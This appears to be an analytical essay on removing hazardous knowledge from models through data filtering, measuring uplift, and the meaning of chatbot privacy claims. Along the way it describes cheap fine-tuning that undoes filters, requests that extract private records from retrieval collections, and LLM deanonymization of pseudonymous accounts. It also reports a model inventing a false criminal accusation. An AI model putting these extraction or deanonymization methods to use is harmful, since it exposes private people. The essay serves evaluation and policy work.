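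For the open-book test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote a multiple-choice question about each of 1,000 abstracts of biology papers from the collection. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. The filtered models did well when the abstract was in their input. In contrast, a suppression method applied after training also made models worse at using the abstract, though further training on the topic overcame this.

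The open-book result is narrower than it may seem. The researchers gave each model the right abstract and asked for one fact from it. The models didn't have to find the abstract, judge whether to trust it or combine it with anything else.

### Filtering since *Deep Ignorance*

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. When they removed whole documents instead, the fraction was about 1/30. Token filtering also reduced accuracy on two sets of medical exam questions to about chance.

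In another version, the medical tokens stayed in the text, but training never rewarded the model for predicting them. The model could still use a medical word to predict the ordinary words after it, and Rathi and Radford point out that it might learn something about medicine this way. A developer who says that training "ignored" a text should therefore state whether the model still processed it.

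Glarou and Jaggi (*DETER*, 2026) combined filtering with active suppression during pretraining. They trained models with 113 million to 1 billion parameters, again using medicine as a substitute for hazardous knowledge. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model assign lower probability to some of the removed medical documents. These documents changed the weights, so the model had training exposure to them even though the purpose of those steps was to make it worse at medicine.

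At the largest model size, the suppressed model needed 2.09 million tokens of further medical training to predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model, while a model with filtering alone needed 0.10 million. That is a twentyfold improvement, but 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01 percent of the text used in pretraining. When the further training ended, the suppressed model still did worse on medical questions than the model with filtering alone, so predicting papers well isn't the same as knowing medicine.

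Filters can also limit specialized biological models. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters on protein sequences. Removing viral proteins from the data made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but had little effect on other proteins. Performance fell more in larger models, though a single family of viruses accounted for most of the drop in the largest one. Further training on the removed sequences restored performance and cost no more than about $80 in computing for the largest model.

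Maiwald and colleagues estimate that someone with suitable data could also undo the filter in *Deep Ignorance* for less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues think the data would be the expensive part, since WMDP and its accompanying documents cost more than $200,000 to produce. That cost may discourage some attackers, but someone who already has the right documents may not need to train a model on them, because they can put the documents in its input.

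These filters all depend on identifying the right text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) calls the need for accurate labels at a huge scale a critical challenge, and investigates an alternative that confines dangerous knowledge to parameters that the developer can later remove. What a developer means by "filtering" also matters. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filters for sexual content and personal data, and leaves detection tailored to individual harms for the future. We can infer little from such filters about whether a model has dangerous scientific knowledge.

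Filtering could also make it harder to teach a model which questions to refuse. Lee, Han and Yun found that models that retained more hazardous knowledge were better at refusing hazardous questions without refusing harmless ones. But Rathi and Radford's token-filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered model did. The two experiments used different models, topics and training methods, so neither settles the question.

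### If a model can search, does filtering matter?

The argument against filtering is that it only removes knowledge from the weights. If the same information is online, a model with a search tool can find it, and the open-book test shows that a filtered model can understand what it finds. O'Brien and colleagues accept that filtering may be less effective when harmful information is easy to search for.

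They also point out that a person could use the same search engine without the model. If a model merely finds a public page, it adds little to what its user could have done alone. This is a good reply when the user needs a single fact, but models can also explain technical pages and combine information from many of them.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices who could use AI models were 4.16 times as accurate on written and programming tasks as novices with only the internet. On three of the four tests with an expert comparison, they also beat experts who had the internet but no AI. The study had just 57 participants, only ten of whom did all the written tests. A few participants found some of the questions online, so even a study of people can have a contamination problem. Still, an effect this large suggests that a search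 engine doesn't give novices everything a model does.

The study can't show how much a filtered model would have helped, because its models had ordinary training. But the models often did better on their own than the novices who used them, and they answered the written tests after a single prompt, apparently without searching. This suggests that much of their advantage came from knowledge and skills in their weights, and a filter might remove some of that knowledge and skill.

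Some knowledge is also hard to find online. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test based on 52 laboratory procedures that scientists had used themselves and that aren't on the web. GPT-6 Astra scored 48.44 percent, compared with 36.4 percent for an expert at the 80th percentile. However, a filter can't remove a procedure that was never in the training data. Filtering helps most with information that was in the data but that a search is unlikely to return, such as a page that has since disappeared or a conclusion that follows only from many scattered documents, like the identity of City 50337.

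A model may also need some knowledge to decide what to look for, since search agents often base their queries on their own hypotheses. When Anthropic had staff with scientific training test Claude Mythos 5.1, they needed their own expertise to phrase questions that got useful information from it, and users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors. Without such expertise, a filtered model might search for the wrong thing or trust a bad page. But it could also learn as it searches, because a general article can supply the technical terms for the next search.

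The strength of the objection depends on who controls the search tool. A company that runs a model on its own servers can block certain results. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that it could give only trusted users access to databases of sensitive material. If the weights are public, anyone can connect the model to any search tool. The objection is therefore strongest for models with public weights, which are also the models for which filtering's resistance to further training is most valuable.

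The objection is convincing for facts that are easy to find, but it remains unproven for long projects, because *Deep Ignorance* gave models the right passage instead of testing whether they could find it. A better experiment would give filtered and unfiltered versions of a model the same search tool and a harmless task that takes many searches. If the filtered version did nearly as well, filtering would offer little protection in practice.

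### What an evaluator should report

Safety researchers usually want to know how much a model adds to what someone could do without it, which they call uplift. Anthropic describes uplift as help in causing serious harm, beyond the help a person could have received from other sources such as internet search engines. Measuring it therefore requires comparing people who have the model with people who have the same other sources but no model.

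An evaluator should report at least four results: the closed-book score, the open-book score, the score with the tools that users will actually have, and the score of people who have those sources but no model. It is also worth testing people who use the model, since they may not get as much out of it as it can do alone. These invented results for two versions of a model show why:

| Condition | Unfiltered model | Filtered model |
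|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 75% | 28% |
| Open-book, with the right passage supplied | 92% | 90% |
| Model with the deployed search tool | 85% | 70% |
| Novices with the search tool and the model | 80% | 68% |
| Novices with the search tool alone | 65% | 65% |

The unfiltered model raises the novices' score by 15 percentage points and the filtered one by only 3, so the filter prevents most of the uplift in this example. The closed-book scores alone would suggest that the filter removed nearly all the knowledge, while the open-book scores alone would suggest that it achieved almost nothing.

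The comparison is fair only if every group of people has the same questions, sources and time, and the questions and their answers aren't online. Even then, it measures uplift only on a test. Finding out whether that uplift carries over to practical work requires a trial like the one in the laboratory.

Evaluators should also say how they count refusals, because a model that refuses a question may know the answer. GPT-6 Astra scored 63.33 percent on a test of practical laboratory knowledge, but 90 percent when OpenAI counted every refusal as correct. Only the second score was above the company's warning threshold of 80 percent.

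### What developers report now

Developers have moved well beyond WMDP, but their reports still make some of these comparisons difficult. OpenAI uses four tests to judge whether GPT-6 Astra could help novices create known biological threats, and compares the results with those of experts. On one set of virology questions, the model scored 55.78 percent, compared with OpenAI's estimate of 31 percent for an expert at the 80th percentile. According to the system card, the model had web search in a separate test on engineered proteins, but the descriptions of the four tests don't mention search, so a reader can't tell whether those scores are closed-book.

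The conditions for the human experts in the virology comparison are clearer. According to Zhang et al., they had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except AI models and colleagues. This is close to comparing the model with people who have the same sources, but because those people were experts, it doesn't show how much the model would help a novice.

In Anthropic's main tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, people had access to the model together with web search and research tools. Experts rated the model's help from 0 to 4, where 0 means nothing useful beyond textbooks or a simple web search. The median rating from biology experts was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time, while one chemistry expert gave it a 0. Using search as the baseline is a real strength of this scale, but without a control group, the experts had to judge what a search would have provided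 rather than measure it.

The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* instead compares its model's WMDP scores with those of three other open models. Its model scored lowest of the four on biology, at 78.1 percent. The comparison helps show whether releasing the model would add to what other models already make available, but not how much any of them adds to what someone could find with a search engine.

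Staff of the UK government's AI Security Institute helped write both *Deep Ignorance* and the study of protein models. *Deep Ignorance* tested models with and without a relevant passage, and the protein study measured the resources needed to restore what a filter had removed. Both used models trained for research, so deployed systems still need to be tested with their actual search tools.

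## What privacy claims about training and conversations mean

Suppose a user pastes an old letter containing a family's address in Dunmarrow into a chatbot and asks for a summary. The address is now in the model's context and almost certainly on the provider's servers. A memory feature may save it as a note, a human reviewer may read it, and the provider may train a later model on it. Four common privacy claims each cover only some of these possibilities: "we do not train on your data", "your data has been deleted", "the model does not remember this chat" and "the model does not store personal data".

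The terms for personal accounts in late 2026 differ between providers, and most of them have exceptions:

| | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on chats | Yes, unless the user opts out | Yes, while "Keep activity" is on | Yes, while the training setting is on |
| After the user deletes a chat | Gone from the servers within 30 days, with exceptions | Chats that people have reviewed stay for up to three years | Gone from the servers within 30 days, with exceptions |
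| Review for safety or quality | Authorized staff and contractors, for four stated purposes | Some chats; safety review continues with "Keep activity" off | Flagged chats, even after an opt-out |
| Temporary chats | No training; a copy may stay for 30 days | No training; kept for 72 hours | No training on "incognito" chats |

### "We do not train on your data"

The claim that conversations aren't used for training is usually true of a personal account only if the user has changed a setting. OpenAI excludes business and API data by default, but may train on chats from personal accounts until the user opts out, and the opt-out covers only new conversations. Anthropic used to train on consumer chats only with the user's permission, but switched to an opt-out system in September 2025, as Wheeler (2025) reported in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*. According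 to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, turning the setting off also keeps earlier chats out of future training. It doesn't affect models already trained on those chats or training runs already in progress.

Feedback can override the setting. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) explains that if a user with "Keep activity" off rates an answer, Google also collects the last 24 hours of that user's chats. It may use these chats to improve its services, including its machine learning, and may keep them for up to three years. Google also states that the settings don't control its use of chats to create anonymized data. A careful privacy claim would therefore cover summaries, ratings and anonymized data as well as the chats.

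"Your data" normally means what the user typed or uploaded. The family in Dunmarrow has no account, so it has no setting to change. If someone else pastes the same letter into a chat with training switched on, or posts it on a public website, a model may train on the address even though the first provider kept its promise.

### "Your data has been deleted"

OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* states that when a user deletes a chat, the company removes it from the account immediately and schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days. The company makes exceptions for security and legal obligations, and for chats already de-identified and separated from the account. If ChatGPT saved a file from the chat separately, the user has to delete that too. Notes saved by a memory feature may also remain.

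De-identification mainly protects the user. Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers, so deleting the account's activity doesn't delete the reviewed copies. But disconnecting the account doesn't by itself remove an address from the text of a letter. OpenAI (2026) promises in its Korean privacy policy not to try to re-identify de-identified data unless the law requires it, but re-identification may still be possible.

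Anthropic's exceptions last longer. It may keep chats for up to two years if its systems flag them as breaking its rules, and it may keep the scores from those systems for up to seven years. It keeps data submitted with feedback for five years. If the user allows training, de-identified chats can stay in the training pipeline for up to five years, but Anthropic won't train future models on a chat the user has deleted.

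For several months in 2025, a US court order in the *New York Times* copyright case required OpenAI to keep chats that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI pointed out that the order didn't change anyone's training settings. A company can keep a chat or train on it without doing both.

Businesses can often negotiate stricter terms, but these may change too. Anthropic normally deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days, and some customers had agreements under which it kept nothing. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic changed those customers' retention rules for its Mythos-class models and any future models with similar capabilities (Anthropic, 2026).

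None of these deletions affects a model that has already trained on the letter, which would need retraining or successful unlearning.

### "The model does not remember this chat"

For an ordinary chatbot this is true of the weights, which stay fixed during a conversation. Users more often want to know whether the product will bring up the letter next month, which depends on its memory features and which old chats the software can search.

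A chat can read old memories without writing new ones. OpenAI lets users choose whether a temporary chat is personalized. A personalized one can use existing memories and custom instructions but doesn't create or update memories. The user may see the Dunmarrow address in a temporary chat because an earlier chat saved it in a note. OpenAI may also keep a copy of the temporary chat for up to 30 days for safety purposes, even though later conversations can't use it.

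Gemini users who don't want a past chat to affect later answers have to delete that chat. Deleting information from a connected app, such as an email in Gmail, may not affect Gemini's answers until days later.

### Differential privacy

A developer that does train on personal data can limit how much any one person's data affects the model. Differential privacy is a mathematical definition of such a limit. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ only in one person's data, and let M be a training procedure that involves some randomness. The procedure is differentially private, with parameters ε and δ, if for every such pair and every set S of possible trained models:

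P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Adding or removing one person's data changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ.

The value of ε makes an enormous difference. Imagine someone who thinks there is a 1 percent chance that a particular person's data were in the training set, and who then studies the finished model. Ignoring δ, the most that the model could raise this suspicion is:

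| ε | e^ε | Highest possible suspicion afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 1.1 | 1.1% |
| 2 | about 7.4 | 6.9% |
| 8 | about 2,981 | 96.8% |

At ε = 0.1, an attacker can learn almost nothing from the model about whether the person took part, but at ε = 8 the guarantee still allows an attacker to be nearly certain. These are worst cases. Real attacks on a model with ε = 8 may be far less accurate, but the evidence for that comes from testing those attacks, not from the guarantee.

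In differentially private training, the program usually calculates a separate gradient for each example, shrinks any gradient above a fixed size, and adds random noise to the total before updating the weights. This limits how far any single example can move the weights, and the noise hides much of that movement. The noise also makes the model worse. When Google released VaultGemma, a differentially private model with a billion parameters, in 2025, it said the model was about as useful as ordinary models from about five years earlier.

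VaultGemma also shows why a developer should state what the guarantee protects. Its ε of at most 2 applies to a single sequence of 1,024 tokens, and one person's details may appear in many sequences. For ten sequences the factor becomes e²⁰, or about 485 million, which is no practical limit. A developer can define the guarantee for all of a user's data, but even that covers only what the user contributed, not what other people wrote about them.

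Differential privacy in training does not protect text in the input. Suppose a model repeats the Dunmarrow letter whenever the letter is in its context. The probability of this is 1 whether or not the family's data were in the training set. The ratio of the two probabilities is therefore 1, which satisfies the definition of differential privacy even with ε = 0, although the model prints the address in the letter.

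### Losing privacy without training exposure

A model can also reveal something that the input never states. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models could infer attributes such as location, income and sex from the comments of 520 Reddit users. GPT-4's first guess was right about 85 percent of the time. In one example, a writer complains about waiting to make a "hook turn" on the way to work, and the model infers that the writer lives in Melbourne, where this unusual turn is common.

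The model combined a clue in the comments with general knowledge about traffic from its weights. The writer need not have appeared in the training data, so neither a training opt-out nor unlearning would have helped. The accuracy figure calls for some caution because human labelers provided the correct answers and had to infer many of the attributes themselves.

Newer systems can go further and identify the writer. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Lermen, Paleka and colleagues used models to match pseudonymous accounts with other profiles, such as Hacker News accounts with LinkedIn pages. When 90 percent of the proposed matches were right, their best method found up to 68 percent of the true matches, while the best older method found almost none. This seriously weakens the idea that a chat is anonymous once the provider has removed the account name, because a long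 chat may contain dozens of clues like the hook turn.

Retrieved documents create a different risk because the person asking may not be entitled to see everything the system can fetch. Zeng and colleagues (2024) showed in *The Good and The Bad* that carefully worded requests could make models repeat private records from the collections they searched. They also found that retrieval made models less likely to reveal their training data, so adding retrieval can protect the training data while exposing the searched records. Deleting those records from the collection or checking the user's permissions before the search addresses the leak directly, while retraining the model does not.

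Models also invent personal details, and some of these turn out to be true. In 2025 the campaign group noyb filed a complaint on behalf of a Norwegian man who had asked ChatGPT about himself. The reply falsely described him as a convicted child murderer, but it gave the right home town and the right number and sex of his children. Some of the correct details may have come from training or from the context, but a model could also guess that a man has three sons and happen to be right.

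The harm to the person concerned may be the same in each case, but the remedy differs. If the model guessed the detail, there is no training text to delete, and filtering the output would work better than retraining.

### "The model does not store personal data"

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, personal data are any information, true or false, relating to an identified or identifiable person. People have rights to see, correct and delete such data, so it matters whether a model's weights contain any.

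Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a July 2024 discussion paper that language models don't store personal data. It said a model holds fragments of words and mathematical relationships between them, which don't identify anyone. On this view, storing a model doesn't count as processing personal data, and people can't demand that a company correct or delete something in the weights. They can still exercise their rights over inputs, outputs and training datasets. The authority also concluded that unlawful training wouldn't by itself make later use of the model unlawful.

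In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, took a different position in its Opinion 28/2024. It decided that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous. For a model to count as anonymous, the chance of extracting personal data about people in the training set must be insignificant, and so must the chance of obtaining such data through queries, intentionally or not. Both conditions take into account all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use. If a developer trained a model unlawfully and the model still holds personal data, the violation may affect whether using the model is lawful, and an authority may order the developer to delete the model.

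The Board's approach fits the technical evidence much better. Hamburg is right that a model has no readable file about the Dunmarrow family and that a correct output can be a coincidence. But the model could still have memorized the address, just as it could have memorized a novel. The weakness of the Board's test is that there is no agreed threshold for "insignificant", so a company and a regulator could accept the same extraction results and disagree about whether the model is anonymous.

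Later guidance and case law have made the answer depend more on circumstances. In July 2025 France's data protection authority, the CNIL, published guidance saying it expects developers to analyze and document whether their models fall under the GDPR, including by testing how well attacks can recover personal data. In September 2025 the EU's highest court ruled in *EDPS v SRB* that data with the names replaced by codes can be personal for one organization but not for another, depending on whether each has realistic means of identifying people. That case wasn't about AI, but similar reasoning could give different answers for a model whose weights anyone can download and one that a company uses only internally.

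### The Munich and London rulings

Copyright courts have faced a similar question about whether weights contain a work. Within a week in November 2025, a court in Munich found that two OpenAI models contained song lyrics, and a court in London found that an image generator was not a copy of the photographs it had trained on. The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright* calls this a direct contradiction. The two cases had less in common than that suggests:

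| | *GEMA v OpenAI* | *Getty Images v Stability AI* |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Munich Regional Court, November 11 | High Court in London, November 4 |
| Model | The language models 4 and 4o, used in ChatGPT | Stable Diffusion, an image generator |
| Evidence | The models reproduced large parts of the lyrics after simple prompts | No evidence that the model had memorized any of the works at issue |
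| Legal question | Do the models and their outputs reproduce the lyrics? | Is the model an "infringing copy" brought into the UK? |
| Result | Mostly in favor of GEMA | Against Getty on copyright |

GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters and publishers, compared the original lyrics with answers from OpenAI's models. The court considered the texts too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence. OpenAI argued that its models only reflect patterns learned from all their training data. The judges decided that the technical details didn't matter as long as the lyrics were "reproducibly contained in the model", in the translation by Taylor Wessing (2025), a law firm. The inference from the models' output to what their weights contain is sound only if nothing in the context, such as a web page fetched by a search tool, could have supplied the lyrics.

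Getty had a weaker case. The law firm Wiggin (2025) explains that Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. Getty also dropped its claim about outputs, partly because Stability had blocked the prompts concerned. Its remaining copyright claim relied on a rule about dealing in infringing articles. *Two AI copyright cases, two very different outcomes* (Bosher, 2025) compares this to importing counterfeit DVDs. Getty accepted that the weights stored no copy of its works, but argued that the model was an infringing copy because making it had involved copying. The judge disagreed because, in her view, something that has never contained a copy of a work can't be an infringing copy.

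Taylor Wessing concludes that the outcomes differed mainly because of the evidence. This is mostly right, since the English judge accepted that image generators can memorize pictures and might have decided differently if Getty had shown that Stable Diffusion could reproduce one of its photographs. But the courts also partly disagreed about the law. The Munich court treated the ability to get a work out of a model as enough, while the English judge asked whether the model stored a copy and described weights as the product of learned patterns.

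The London judgment also relied on expert evidence that the training collection took up about 220 terabytes and the model only 3.44 gigabytes. A file 64,000 times smaller can't hold all the images, but it could hold a few of them.

How much of a book's text a model can reproduce depends heavily on the book. The plaintiffs in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a US case decided in June 2025, were authors, including the writer of *Sandman Slim*. Taylor Wessing reports that their expert couldn't get any Llama model to produce more than 50 words and punctuation marks from their books. This fits the extraction results for *Sandman Slim*, but it would be a poor guide to what Llama models can do with *Harry Potter*.

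Neither November ruling settles whether developers need a license to train. Bosher overstates the rulings by writing that both courts required one. The London court never decided the point, and the judge later had wording added to her order to make this clear, according to Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings*. The Munich court accepted that an exception for text and data mining can cover copying works to assemble a training dataset, as Meese (2025) explains in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*. It held that the exception doesn't cover memorized lyrics in the finished model.

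Both cases have gone to appeal. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists the German case as pending at the Munich Higher Regional Court. Getty took its case to the Court of Appeal in late 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*.

In July 2026 the Munich Regional Court applied its reasoning to music, ruling against Suno, a company whose model generates songs. Rath (2026) reports in *Klage der Gema* that Suno must pay damages. The judges again found memorized works in the model. They compared it to JPEG and MP3 files, which also discard some of the original but still count as copies (The Freelance, *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright*, 2026). The comparison is sound only for works that someone can extract from the model.

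These rulings don't transfer easily to personal data. A model is much more likely to produce a birth year or a common surname by chance than a long song lyric, so a match between the output and the training data proves much less. The Munich case also shows that a remedy can be hard to carry out. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* reports that the court acknowledged that developers can't easily remove training data from a model, and suggests filters on outputs as one way to comply. But a filter would leave in place the copy that the court found in the weights.

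### Evidence for each claim

Outsiders can disprove the claim about training more easily than they can confirm it. A researcher could open many accounts, turn training off and plant a different canary in each. Detecting the canaries in a later model would be strong evidence against the claim, but failing to detect them would be only weak evidence for it. An auditor with inside access could do better by following the marked chats from the server to the files that the training programs read. The audit could still miss copies in systems that the auditor never sees.

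Verifying deletion also requires access to the provider's internal systems. Storage logs can show when a program deleted a chat, and an auditor can then search backups, saved files and review queues for the marked text. Asking the chatbot about the text doesn't test deletion, because the servers can hold a copy that the model can't read.

The claim about memory is the easiest to check, because the operator can search the context of a new chat for the address. A user can also test it by telling one account an invented detail that is hard to guess, then asking about it in new chats from both that account and a fresh one. If only the first account produces the detail, the product has carried it over. If neither does, the product may still have stored the detail but not have retrieved it as relevant.

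The best evidence against a claim that a model's weights contain no personal data is the model producing a detail that is too specific to guess and that nothing in the input could have supplied. Failed extraction is harder to interpret, because it shows only that the attacks the testers tried did not work for the people they asked about. Differential privacy covers all attacks on the trained model, including ones nobody has invented yet. To rely on it, a regulator would need to know ε, δ and whether the guarantee protects a sequence or a person. Someone would also need to check the training code, because one mistake in how it adds noise can make the stated ε meaningless.
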